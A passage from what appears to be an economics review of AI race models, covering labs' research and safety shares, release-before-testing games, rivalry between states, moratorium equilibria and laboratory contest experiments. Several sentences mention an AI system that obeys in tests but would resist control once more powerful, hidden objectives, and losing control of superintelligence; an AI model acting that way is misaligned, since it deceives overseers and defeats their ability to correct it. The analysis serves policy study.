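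| | Hurdle, % a month | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Without the hazard externality | 2.75 | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Without the contest | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Even a research share of 0.06 per cent, which is close to a ban, gets the labs to the end in under six years, because Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and labs therefore have far more of it later. For the same reason, halving the share from 50 to 25 per cent delays arrival by only four months. If a common rule could delay arrival by no more than a year, the best rule would set the research share at 7.7 per cent and leave a 47 per cent chance of catastrophe.

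### How much the contest explains

All these figures describe a scenario. The 18 months and the 75 per cent are judgments from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes that racing labs put half their compute into research, then chooses the κ that makes this their best choice. The 7.5 per cent is therefore a remainder, the amount the contest would have to contribute if labs raced that fast, and nobody has measured it. The resulting κ does not look extreme, since it gives a lab a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals a 55 per cent chance of winning the prize.

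The contest's share of the added risk also depends on which force one removes first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the way to its level under the common rule. Removing the externality first lowers it to 33 per cent, so removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39 per cent of the gap. The order matters because each force multiplies the effect of the other. A lab that sees a third of the danger behaves as though every gain from speed, including the gain from beating its rivals, were three times as large. Gan reports the average of the two shares, 65 per cent.

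The contest explains less when the danger is lower. If the chance of catastrophe at racing speed is 25 per cent, the average falls to 44 per cent, and the externality accounts for more than half the gap. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent, although those cover more than a full-speed takeoff. If racing carried a risk below about 12 per cent, discounting and the externality would push labs past the 50 per cent share even if none of them cared about beating the others.

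### Time taken from safety, and safety added back

In this model, racing leaves safety researchers less time. Safety compute grows eightfold over 18 months, along with everything else, but the researchers learn only enough in that time to cut the danger of any later stage to 21 per cent of what it would have been. In 69 months they would cut it to 0.3 per cent. A lab's accounts would show a steady share of compute going to safety, and a rising amount, even while its safety work fell far short of what a common rule would allow.

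Gan's model cannot show whether a racing lab would also cut its safety budget. Serving customers adds nothing to the labs' payoff above, so a lab free to choose would move the compute it uses to serve customers into safety. Gan instead imposes higher safety shares on every lab and works out how the labs respond.

| Safety share | Research share when racing | Catastrophe when racing | Catastrophe under a common rule |
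|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 59% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

In the last row the racing labs serve no customers, which no company could sustain, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size. Safer development makes each month of delay less valuable, so labs use part of the improvement to go faster. When Gan makes safety research a quarter more productive, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 per cent if the labs kept the same pace, but they speed up and it falls only to 66. Stafford and colleagues found the same risk compensation between states. Here it is only partial, because the faster race cancels between 26 and 34 per cent of the gain. Mandatory safety spending would still help a good deal, though much less than a limit on speed.

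How much ground a lab loses in a race by doing more safety research depends on where the compute comes from. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper about a single regulated lab, models a case in which the extra compute comes from customers while capability research keeps its schedule. If customers give up 11.5 per cent of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, and safety research gets more of its compute early, the chance of catastrophe in the model falls from 75 to 51 per cent. A lab in a race could in principle do this without falling behind in capability, but it would lose revenue, and perhaps the customers themselves, to rivals who kept serving them.

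### More labs, one careful lab, and open publication

In Gan's model, adding labs raises the racing hurdle from 5.0 per cent for two labs to 8.3 for three and 10.6 for four. Research rises from 11 per cent of compute to 50 and then 95, the most that the 5 per cent safety share allows. The chance of catastrophe rises from 53 per cent to 75 and then 81. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that fragmentation adds risk, but they divide a fixed pool among the labs, whereas each new lab in Gan's model brings its own compute. Gan's result partly reflects a convention that gives each lab a smaller share of the total hazard as the number of labs grows. If each lab's hazard is fixed instead, labs may slow down when another joins, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, up to five labs.

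The two models differ more over what happens when one lab slows down alone. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, a firm that convincingly commits to caution in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues should lead its competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model, the response depends on the prize. If one lab slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down if Π/B is greater than N(N − 2), and speed up if it is less. Gan's baseline is exactly on the boundary, so rivals don't react to a small slowdown. They do react to a drastic one. If one lab drops to 0.06 per cent research, the other two drop from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk falls to 57 per cent. This reduction in risk is 27 per cent of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three labs.

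Complete openness would slow the labs as much as a common rule. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, all of them would work from one shared frontier. A lab that did more research would move every lab forward and gain no lead, so the contest would disappear. The externality would disappear too, because each lab's research would move both the common date and the shared hazard by 1/N of what the whole industry could. The benefit and the risk that each lab weighs would shrink equally, so it would stop where V = r.

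No real policy would make openness that complete. A lab that publishes three months late has a three-month lead, and a lab that keeps its best results private again has a reason to hurry. Publication also gives the findings to foreign rivals, whom Gan leaves out of this model. A government worried about another country would probably resist openness for that reason, even if it accepted that openness would reduce the pressure on its own labs to race.

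### Releasing before the tests are finished

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) covers a later stage, when two firms have already built their systems. Each can release now, or test for a period first and release if the test finds nothing wrong. A firm that releases first keeps a larger market share when its rival follows, because users' data improve its product and customers find it hard to switch.

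Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the technology is unsafe, and that the two systems are so similar that either both are safe or neither is. The whole market is worth 100 per period with a safe product. An unsafe product costs its sellers 1,000 in liability, and they then withdraw it. Testing always reveals the truth, and a firm that goes first alone keeps 70 per cent of the market. The formulas of Choi and colleagues give these expected payoffs for one firm:

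| | Rival tests first | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm tests first** | 45 | 27 |
| **Firm releases now** | 53 | 40 |

Each firm does better by releasing now, whatever its rival does, so both skip the tests and earn 40 each when they could have earned 45 each by testing. If the first firm to release keeps only 60 per cent of the market, releasing while the rival tests earns 44, less than the 45 from both testing. Each firm then does best by matching its rival, so the same technology and market can lead both to test or both to release, depending on what each expects the other to do. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by fear of missing out.

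The rush is more likely when the firms use similar technology. If one system is safe, the other probably is too, so a firm that waits can expect to face an established competitor. Similarity has the opposite effect when tests are poor. Each firm can then learn more by watching its rival's customers than by testing, so it prefers the rival to go first. The firms may then release early less often than would maximise their joint profits. Competition between labs can therefore delay deployment, at least when a firm can withdraw a faulty product before it does lasting damage. That condition is much more likely to hold for a chatbot that gives bad advice than for a system that has escaped its owner's control.

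### Labs inside rival countries

A government that fears a foreign rival can make winning the race between its own labs more valuable, through contracts and lighter rules, or it can combine the labs into a single project.

Government contracts can speed up or slow down the race between labs, depending on how much of the money goes to the winner. In Gan's baseline, each of the three labs has a value of 1 that it keeps whoever wins, and the prize is worth 3. If the government adds contracts worth 6 and the winner gets them all, the prize rises to 9 and its share of the total stakes from 50 to 75 per cent. For that share, Gan reports 95 per cent research and an 81 per cent chance of catastrophe. If each lab instead gets a third of the contracts regardless of who is ahead, the prize's share falls to 25 per cent, research to 8 per cent and the chance of catastrophe to 49 per cent.

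Contracts also give firms more resources. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, this support can lower the risk of doom when there are few firms but raises it when there are many. Dziuda concludes in the Harris School of Public Policy article that governments might limit the number of competitors and then support them.

Lighter rules can reduce safety work even if the labs do not compete with each other. If the government in the release example lowered liability from 1,000 to 800, the two firms would each earn 50 by releasing immediately and 45 by testing, so they would skip the tests even if they could coordinate perfectly. A race between countries would have caused the loss of testing, but that cause would not be visible in a study of competition between the firms. Choi and colleagues suggest that international competition may already be leading national authorities to concentrate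 on lowering barriers to entry. They offer this as a possible reason competition authorities have neglected AI safety, but do not test it. Easier entry would also add labs, which raises Gan's racing hurdle.

Theories of conflict within and between groups give a reason to doubt that a foreign threat intensifies the domestic race. Münster and Staal (2011), in *War with Outsiders Makes Peace Inside*, divide people into groups that first decide together how much to spend on fighting outsiders. Each member then splits what is left between production and fighting the other members. Both contests take the logit form. If output equals the resources put into production, internal fighting stops once

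1/Z ≥ a(M − 1)/M,

where Z is the output of all the groups together, a the decisiveness of the contest inside each group and M the number of members in each.

In an example with two countries of two labs each, where every lab has one unit of resources and a is 1, domestic fighting stops when total output is 2 or less. If the countries do not fight, each lab puts half its resources into production and half into fighting its domestic rival. If each country has its labs put a quarter of their resources into the foreign contest, domestic fighting falls to a quarter and production stays at a half. If that share rises to a half, domestic fighting stops. Up to that point, fighting the other country does not reduce output, so each country has its labs commit at least half their resources to it. Production is no higher than before, because the foreign contest uses all the resources that domestic fighting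 used to waste. A more decisive foreign contest would start to reduce production as well.

*Simultaneous inter- and intra-group conflicts* (Münster, 2004) also finds that people fight less within their groups when the contest between groups becomes more decisive. *Identity Conflict with Cross-Border Spillovers* (Bakshi and Dasgupta, 2016) models groups in two connected territories. In the model, when conflict between groups rises, conflict within them falls, but total conflict rises and output falls. If safety work is part of output, a foreign threat could therefore ease the race between domestic labs and still reduce safety work.

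These theories assume that resources spent on one contest are unavailable for the other. That is reasonable for soldiers, who cannot be at the border and in the capital at once. The assumption fits AI labs poorly, because a more capable model helps a company against domestic competitors and also helps its country against foreign ones. A foreign threat then raises the return on capability spending without drawing resources away from the domestic contest. The calming effect should be strongest for work that has no commercial use, such as a weapons system built by engineers who would otherwise have worked on the lab's products.

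Peace within each group also requires someone who can decide for the whole group. Münster and Staal find that when members choose their own contributions to the outside contest, they may keep fighting each other if their incentives to do so are strong and their incentives to fight outsiders are comparatively weak. Labs that set their own budgets are in this position, so for them the argument that an outside threat raises the prize and speeds up the race seems better founded than the argument that it brings peace.

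Pooling the labs would supply the missing decision-maker and end the domestic contest, but the models differ on where the freed resources would go. In the example with two countries, suppose the decisiveness of the foreign contest is 0.5, on the same scale as a. If both countries pool their labs, they no longer need an outside fight to keep the peace at home, so foreign fighting falls from half of each lab's resources to nothing and production doubles. If the decisiveness of the foreign contest is 1 or more, pooling changes nothing, because the countries already have enough reason to fight each other. In Münster's model, by contrast, members put more into the contest between groups when the contests inside groups become less decisive. His groups fight both contests simultaneously, so a group cannot start an outside fight first to prevent an inside one.

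Gan's hurdle gives a rough idea of how much pooling labs could reduce the risk, although Gan treats rivalry between countries in a separate model. With three domestic labs and one foreign lab competing, the hurdle is 10.6 per cent and the chance of catastrophe is 81 per cent. Pooling the three domestic labs leaves two competitors and lowers the hurdle to 5.0 per cent and the chance of catastrophe to 53 per cent. But these figures assume that the losing side keeps a valuable business. If the loser of a race between countries keeps nothing, π is 1 and the hurdle for two competitors is 8.0 per cent, almost the same as in the original race between three companies. The pooled lab would also have three labs' compute to use in the race.

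## When a threat leaves safety intact or raises it

Safety work can make a system more useful. An army gains little from drones that fire on its own troops, and few customers will pay for an AI agent that ignores instructions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a civilisational disaster, lists the benefits of reliable systems among the things that can keep competition from reducing safety. Most of the models discussed so far instead treat safety work as a competitive disadvantage. In *Racing to the Precipice*, every unit of safety lowers a team's score, and Catalini and colleagues assume that alignment slows the growth of capability.

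### When safety helps a lab win

Suppose the two labs from the budget illustration need both kinds of spending to win. Each lab's strength in the contest is

G<sup>1−a</sup> × S<sup>a</sup>,

where G is its capability spending, S its safety spending and a the contribution of safety to strength. The ratio form turns the two strengths into odds. A lab that cared only about winning would put a share a of its budget into safety, because that mix makes the strongest system. If a is 0.2, the share is 20 per cent.

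Labs also want to survive and to win something valuable, so they may start with a safety share above or below a. A greater threat gives winning more weight and pulls the share towards a, raising it if it was below and lowering it if it was above. Even without the formula, a threat increases safety work if an extra unit of spending would improve the odds of winning more when spent on safety than on capability.

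The link has to be strong to protect a large safety budget. In the version of the illustration where capability makes the prize larger, labs that do not care who wins put 75 per cent of their budgets into safety. If losing then comes to cost them the whole prize, at m = 1, the share falls to 39 per cent when safety adds nothing to strength and to 48 per cent when a is 0.2. It would rise only if a were above 0.75. A lab that starts at 5 per cent, on the other hand, would raise its share under threat if a were anything above 0.05. (Even where the share falls, larger budgets can raise the amount.)

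Governments can strengthen the link deliberately. In the Perry World House collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would enforce common standards, possibly including safety protocols. One reason they give for companies to join is that governments might pay more for systems that comply.

### Safety work that does not help anyone win

A threat gives rivals a reason to invest only in safety that improves a system's performance before the contest is over. A system that obeys in tests and in battle, but would resist control once it became much more powerful, is as useful in that contest as one that stays obedient. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that the first AGI might be safe enough and dangerous misalignment could appear only in its successors.

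A race reduces the value of tests meant to show when to stop. Researchers check models for dangerous capabilities and hidden objectives, but a developer that has ruled out holding a model back can do little with the results. Methods for safely using a model that may be misaligned have a similar weakness, because most researchers expect them to work only up to a certain level of capability.

Threatened states may regard some safeguards as defects. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a superintelligent system would have to put moral or constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, much as soldiers should refuse illegal orders. A commander who fears losing a war may prefer a system that never refuses. A safety budget could therefore grow under threat while shifting towards reliability and obedience and away from work on what happens after a victory.

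### Why a worse disaster may deter nobody

The fear of a shared disaster might restrain rivals even if safety work did nothing for their odds. David Tan, a finance scholar, disputes this in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Two countries can each deploy AGI. The first to do so pays a cost I. With probability π its system is aligned and brings it a value V, and otherwise both countries suffer a disaster that costs each of them D. If the winner takes everything, they expect

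leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D.

A country deploys once leading is better than following. The expected disaster is the same in either case, so the condition reduces to πV > I, which does not depend on the size of the disaster.

For example, let π be 0.8, I be 8 and D be 100. Each country is willing to deploy once V passes 10, but deployment has a positive expected value only once V passes 35. Tan calls the range between those values the "suicide region". At V = 20, the leader expects −12 and the follower −20, whereas both would get 0 if neither deployed. If D rises to 1,000, the countries are still willing to deploy once V passes 10, but deployment has a positive expected value only once V passes 260, so the region becomes ten times as wide.

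Matters get worse when each country trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. Suppose each thinks its own system has an 80 per cent chance of being aligned and its rival's has a 70 per cent chance. Each then believes that going first lowers the risk of disaster by 10 percentage points, which is worth 10 when D is 100. That exceeds the cost of 8, so each would deploy even a system with no economic value. In this case a larger D makes the countries hurry more.

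Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that does not strike first survives. Waiting is then worth 0 instead of −20, and the threshold in the example rises from 10 to 35. Tan acknowledges that the result for AGI depends on assuming the rival will deploy anyway, so that waiting prevents nothing. In Abraham and colleagues' model, he writes, countries are still deciding whether to race, whereas in his they are already racing and take each other's acceleration for granted.

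A small change to his payoffs shows how much the assumption matters. If there is a probability h that the rival will hold back when the first country does, that country deploys only when

V > (I + h(1 − π)D) / π.

When h is 0.1, the threshold is 12.5 for a D of 100 and 35 for a D of 1,000. Even a 10 per cent chance of avoiding the disaster by waiting makes the size of the disaster matter again.

### A leader that can slow down

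Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which models two firms that can slow down at any time. In the model, safety research advances steadily but more slowly than a firm at full speed, and a disaster can happen only while the leading system is more advanced than safety research can handle.

Suppose a firm at full speed makes its own profits grow at 40 per cent a year and its rival's shrink at 20 per cent. Safety research moves half as fast. Two firms that race then see their profits grow at 20 per cent a year, and two that keep to the pace of safety research see 10 per cent. In the simplest version of the model, the risk of disaster is constant whenever the frontier is ahead of safety, and the outcome depends on its size:

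- Below 10 per cent a year, the firms cannot sustain permanent restraint, because racing together is better for both than pacing together.
- Between 10 and 20 per cent, both racing forever and keeping to the pace of safety research are equilibria.
- Above 20 per cent, racing whatever happens is no longer an equilibrium.

The upper limit is the growth a leading firm gives up by slowing down alone. Above that limit, the leader does better by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never does. The leader can lower the risk by itself because the risk depends on the most advanced system, and a follower adds none until it catches up. In the restrained equilibrium, the follower races until it catches up, and then both firms advance at the pace of safety research.

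However, firms may hold back too late. If the annual risk is 25 per cent and firms discount future profits at the same rate, two evenly matched firms will wait for safety research only if it can catch up within about two and a half years. Otherwise they keep racing, even though the risk is well above the upper limit.

Secrecy matters most at intermediate levels of risk, where restraint depends on the threat that a rival will respond to cheating. At an annual risk of 12 per cent, the firms in this example can sustain restraint only if each sees the other's progress within about 17 months. At 15 per cent, they can tolerate a delay of up to about four years.

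In this model, a disaster's only effect is to end the firms' profits. Executives who also cared about their own survival would find restraint easier. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

### When a moratorium is in a state's own interest

In Roussel and colleagues' model, two states each choose whether to race or pause. The winner causes a catastrophe with a probability of 15 per cent if it raced and zero if it paused. A safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat 1 − W and a catastrophe −C, so W is how much worse a safe defeat is than a safe victory. A state that pauses is less likely to win but still can.

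For two equally capable states, with W = 1 and little uncertainty about the technology, the formulas imply that a mutual pause is stable once C reaches about 1.6, meaning that a catastrophe is 1.6 times as bad as a victory is good. Pausing while the rival races is the better choice only once C reaches about 8.9, because a lone pause lowers the risk of catastrophe only from 15 to 12 per cent but cuts the state's chance of winning from 50 to 18 per cent.

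Between the two thresholds, it is stable for both states to pause and also for both to race, so the outcome depends on what each state expects the other to do. More uncertainty about the technology makes pausing easier, because a state that cuts corners gains less. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2.

The two states may choose differently when one has a large lead. If the front-runner would win 95 per cent of the time when both are equally cautious, it pauses regardless of what the laggard does. The laggard still races unless C is at least 3.9. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome Subversion, because the laggard takes advantage of the front-runner's caution.

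### What holding back achieves

The three models disagree because they make different assumptions about how much risk one side can remove by holding back.

| Model | If one side holds back | Effect on the risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Tan | Its rival deploys at once | None |
| Fudenberg and Koh | A follower catches up, then may also slow down | A leader can remove the risk until the follower catches up |
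| Roussel and colleagues | Its rival may race or pause | Falls from 15 to 12 per cent if the rival races, and from 12 per cent to zero if it pauses |

Tan's assumption best fits two rivals with finished systems, each expecting the other to deploy within days. Earlier in a race, when one side has a visible lead and further progress takes months, that side can gain by slowing down. The argument that disaster risk deters nobody is therefore much more convincing for the end of a race than for its beginning.

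Recent evidence is inconclusive. The United States and China sped up in 2024 and 2025 while researchers were warning of extinction, which Tan considers consistent with his result. Roussel and colleagues cite the same warnings, along with opinion polls, summits and new government safety institutes, as signs that states increasingly fear a catastrophe and may soon prefer a moratorium. Both could be right if fear has grown, but not yet enough to make states pause.

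### A trust problem instead of a prisoner's dilemma

Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence creates a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because each side prefers restraint as long as the other shows it too. They assume for the sake of argument that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. A rival with nuclear weapons would then have reason to attack the project before it was finished. If the project survived, its owners might lose control of a system stronger than any army. If they kept control, a few people would hold enough power to end democracy at home.

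Racing alone would therefore be worse than mutual restraint. Suppose a country agrees with its rival that neither will build the technology, and then considers building it anyway. If building it carries a 10 per cent risk of disaster, breaking the agreement is worse than keeping it when a disaster is more than nine times as bad as winning is good. How bad it would be to lose doesn't affect this calculation, because a rival that is not building cannot win. It does matter in the model of Roussel and colleagues, where two states that pause are still competing and one of them eventually wins.

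Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the payoffs that advocates of racing seem to assume. They first lower the payoff from a mutual race because it adds to the risk of catastrophe, then lower the payoff from racing alone because the winner may not gain a decisive advantage. The table shows their numbers beside Katzke and Futerman's. Only numbers in the same column can be meaningfully compared.

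| Payoff to one country | Advocates of racing | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, revised | Katzke and Futerman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Only this country races | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With Katzke and Futerman's numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 per cent chance that its rival will do the same. They therefore think verification can support an agreement even if it is far from perfect.

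The case for racing is weaker with the revised numbers in the middle column. A country gets 3 whether or not it races if its rival holds back, and it does better by racing if its rival races. So if it cannot influence its rival, racing never leaves it worse off. If racing alone were worth 2 instead, the country would hold back when it thought its rival was at least 50 per cent likely to do the same.

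Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum save the argument by claiming that a country's restraint makes its rival more likely to hold back too. Suppose the rival holds back with a probability of 70 per cent if the country does, but only 20 per cent if the country races. Restraint is then worth 2.1 and racing 1.4. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, a case they consider unrealistic.

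### The case for racing

Advocates of racing first point to what a hostile winner could do. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Katzke and Futerman quote, writes of superintelligence that "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't". An authoritarian government with that power could abolish free elections, control whole populations and keep itself in power permanently. The investor Marc Andreessen's firm calls Chinese dominance of AI the technology's "single greatest risk", in a passage that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote.

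Another advocate, Hunter Ash, rejects the comparison with nuclear deterrence. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes his argument that "they win and you lose" because the loser cannot build its own system in time to retaliate. He also thinks a treaty would be nearly impossible to enforce.

According to this argument, racing reduces safety but is still worthwhile. Suppose racing lowers the chance of a hostile victory by 30 percentage points and raises the chance of a disaster by 5. Racing is then better unless a disaster is more than six times as bad as a hostile victory, so someone who thinks permanent tyranny is nearly as bad as extinction would favor racing. The case is strongest if the rival would race anyway and take less care, since much of the accident risk would then exist whatever one's own country did.

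Racing might also improve safety later. In the models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu, a leader can be more careful as its lead grows. Advocates of racing also argue that researchers need advanced systems to learn how to align them, and that such systems could do much of the alignment research themselves.

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a state would choose to build superintelligence. The state sees a 10 per cent risk of losing control if it builds and a 20 per cent chance that China will build if it does not, and it considers the two outcomes equally bad. An agreement that cut the chance of China building to below 10 per cent would reverse the decision. The critics and the advocates therefore disagree mainly about whether the rival's behaviour is fixed. Rendall and colleagues warn that Washington could goad Beijing into a race to superintelligence by promoting the idea of one.

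Critics also doubt that a lead would improve safety much. Katzke and Futerman argue that a rival that still hopes to win has less reason to attack, but a race that close leaves no time for caution. A rival that has fallen hopelessly behind may use force. Thieves may also steal the leader's advantage, or the leader may lose control of the system that provides it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that laws and institutions cannot adapt as fast as software changes.

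In the Perry World House collection, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not let a country safely disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival, because the rival could use decoys and other countermeasures and the attacker could never test its plan under real conditions. If he is right, the rival has less reason to strike first, which weakens one of Katzke and Futerman's warnings. But losing the race would also be far less dangerous, which weakens the case for accepting extra accident risk.

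### When crowding out fails

The greater the military threat, the more each side will do the safety work that helps it win, without having to trust the other. This applies to work that makes AI systems reliable and obedient, but hardly at all to precautions against what a system might do after the victory.

Other safety work depends on restraint. One side may slow down alone if the danger is great enough to justify losing ground and its rival is far enough behind for the pause to lower the risk. A smaller danger is enough to justify both sides slowing down together, but each must think the other will probably hold back and must be able to check whether it does.

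More hostility can make restraint harder or easier. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, increasing the harm from losing from 0.7 to 1 raises the C needed for a stable mutual pause from 0.8 to 1.6, and for a lone pause from 5.9 to 8.9. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, greater harm from a rival's progress need not make restraint harder. If that progress made a firm's profits shrink at 30 per cent a year instead of 20, an annual disaster risk of 5 per cent, instead of 10, would be enough to sustain restraint, because the firms would gain less from racing together.

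## Laboratory tests of the models

The contest models assume that people anticipate what their rivals will do and choose the response that benefits them most. Economists test this assumption by having volunteers, mostly students, play the games for money. Abbink points out in *Laboratory Experiments on Conflict* that real wars are a poor test because no two differ in only one respect.

### Rich and poor rivals

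Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, tested the guns-versus-butter model in 24 experiments with 279 participants. Each pair split the pot in the proportions given by the ratio form, instead of one winner taking it all. Endowments were equal in some treatments and very unequal in others. Decisiveness, m, was either 1 or 4, and players either kept the same partner or changed partners between rounds.

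The two values of m lead to different predictions for unequal rivals. If the rivals start with budgets of 100 and 300, the model predicts that both end up with 100 at m = 1. At m = 4, the poorer side still puts its whole budget into fighting, but it ends up with about 35 and the richer side with about 127, so the ratio between them grows from 3 to 1 to about 3.6 to 1.

According to Abbink, the paradox of power appeared where the model predicted it and nowhere else. Players also fought harder at the higher m. They generally fought a little less than the equilibrium amount, but far more than the minimal amount that would have maximized the pair's combined earnings. Poor players usually held something back in treatments where the model predicted they would spend their whole endowment on fighting, but any mistake in those treatments had to reduce fighting because players could not spend more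 than they had.

Players who kept the same partner moved further from the equilibrium, towards cooperation. Choices in the sixteenth round were also further from the equilibrium than choices overall, and when one partner fought less than predicted, the other tended to as well. Durham and colleagues think the players may have been learning to cooperate, although uncooperative behaviour dominated throughout.

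### Predators and producers

Carter and Anderton tested Grossman and Kim's model of weapons and fortifications, with the defender moving first. The model predicts that as attack becomes more effective, there will first be no predation, then an attacker who produces nothing, then a mixture of production and attack. Abbink reports that more than half of all outcomes matched the prediction exactly, and more than two thirds did so in the final rounds. Attackers made the most profitable choice 86 per cent of the time. Defenders, who had to guess what the attacker would do, did so 65 per cent of the time. An earlier paper on the same model, *An Experimental Test of a Predator-Prey Model of Conflict* (Anderton 1997), found that players did most of their adjusting in the first several of eight periods.

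Duffy and Kim (2003), in *Anarchy in the Laboratory (and the Role of the State)*, let people choose which side to be on. In each of 30 rounds, ten students decided whether to be producers or predators, and producers decided how much of their time to spend on defence. Let D be a producer's defence time divided by production time, and P the number of predators per producer. Producers keep a share

D / (D + θP)

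of what they make, where θ is again the effectiveness of attack. A producer does best by setting D equal to √(θP), and the two occupations pay equally when D = θ. Both conditions hold only if D and P are each equal to θ, so more effective predation brings both more predators and more defence. Duffy and Kim set θ at 3.4. With ten players and defence in steps of 10 per cent, the equilibrium has seven predators and three producers, who spend 70 per cent of their time on defence.

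In three other sessions, an eleventh student acted as a government. This student set one level of defence for all producers and earned the same as a producer. The best choice is 80 per cent, which is just enough to make predation unprofitable.

| Last ten rounds | Predicted defence | Actual defence | Predicted predators | Actual predators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No government | 70% | 56% | 7 | Slightly more than 7 |
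| Government | 80% | 79% | 0 | 0.6 |

In the treatment without a government, one session accounts for most of the gap in defence. Its producers spent only 29 per cent of their time on defence in the last ten rounds, and twice all ten players became predators, so there was nothing to steal. Each treatment had only three sessions, too few to estimate how often such a collapse would occur.

In equilibrium, the government raises each player's earnings from between 41 and 60 cents a round to $1.20. It works like a common rule, and the three students playing the government found the right level after about ten rounds. All three still occasionally tried 70 per cent, hoping that everyone would go on producing, but had little success. The experiment made the government's job easy in that nobody could disobey the rule and the person setting it had no interests apart from those of the producers.

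### Spending too much to win

In contests for a fixed prize, by contrast, people usually spend far more than the equilibrium amount. *Experimental Research on Contests* (Sheremeta, 2018) reports an average excess of 72 per cent across 30 experiments that used the ratio form with m = 1. In one dataset, almost 80 per cent of participants spent more than predicted, and in some experiments the average participant lost money.

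In the earlier example with a prize of 200, an excess of that size would leave each side with 14 on average instead of 50.

Sheremeta reviews several explanations:

- **Joy of winning.** In one experiment, people competed for money and then for no prize at all. Those who paid to win nothing also spent more when there was money to win.
- **Mistakes.** The equilibrium is a fairly small part of what people could spend, so random errors tend to push the average up.
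- **Relative standing.** Some people want to earn more than their rivals, even if that lowers their own earnings.
- **Impulsiveness.** People who did worse on a test of whether they stop to check an intuitive answer tended to overspend more.

These explanations have different implications for governments and companies. Analysts can check a government's calculations, which should reduce mistakes, but they can do little about a leader who wants to win for its own sake or to stay ahead of a particular rival.

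The lack of overspending in the guns-versus-butter experiments is harder to explain. Durham's pairs shared their output, so nobody won outright, and spending on fighting left less to share. Either difference from a fixed-prize contest might have restrained them. A race between AI labs partly resembles both kinds of experiment. One lab may win outright, as in a fixed-prize contest, but money taken from safety makes the prize less likely to survive. In the two-lab budget illustration, with m and w at 1, overspending by 72 per cent would raise capability's share from 50 to 86 per cent and cut the chance of avoiding disaster from 50 to 14 per cent. If the labs behaved like Durham's participants, capability's share would be somewhat below 50 per cent.

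### What changes spending

The models predict whether spending will rise or fall better than they predict how much people will spend. Sheremeta finds support for most of the predicted changes, including the four below. The last column gives the nearest equivalent in an AI race.

| What increases | Total spending | Equivalent in an AI race |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the prize | Rises | Higher cost of losing |
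| Number of contestants | Rises, though each may spend less | More labs |
| Role of luck | Falls | Lower decisiveness |
| Gap in strength | Falls, as weaker players cut back | A clear leader |

The table omits larger budgets because theory predicts that, in a fixed-prize contest, increasing a budget has no effect once it covers the equilibrium amount. *The Effects of Conflict Budget on the Intensity of Conflict* (Baik, Chowdhury and Ramalingam, 2019) tested this with 267 students in groups of three. The members of each group competed with each other for 180 tokens in each of 25 rounds, and the equilibrium was to spend 40 tokens per person. Students with 90 tokens to spend per round spent 46 on average, those with 180 spent 70, and those with 540 spent 46.

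Spending did not keep rising with the budget, as it should have if mistakes alone caused overspending, since people with more money have more room for error. Baik and colleagues suggest that people with a lot of money care less about winning more of it. To test this, they gave another set of students 180 tokens to spend plus a fixed payment that they could not use in the contest. These students spent less than the others with 180 tokens, and about as much as those with 540.

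Everyone in a group had the same budget, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people respond when only a rival grows richer. The prize was also small compared with the largest budget, whereas a government that thinks its survival is at stake may care about winning however rich it becomes. The timing of the money can also matter. Baik and colleagues mention an experiment by Price and Sheremeta in which people fought harder when they received the money for 20 rounds at the start than when they received a smaller sum each round.

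### How rivals reach peace

The ratio form rules out mutual disarmament in equilibrium, but Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues (2013) let players avoid the contest in *On the Escalation and De-Escalation of Conflict*. If both players spent nothing on conflict, each kept what they had produced. Otherwise, a lottery chose a winner, who decided how much of the loser's output to take. A player who cares only about money should still spend half of the endowment on conflict, even if the same two players meet a fixed number of times.

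When the same two people played repeatedly, some pairs stopped fighting altogether, often after fighting heavily at first. To stop, players had to leave themselves open to attack and decline to take a defeated opponent's output. Durham's pairs had rarely reached lasting peace. Lacomba and colleagues suggest this was because Durham's game had no completely peaceful outcome and gave winners no chance to show goodwill.

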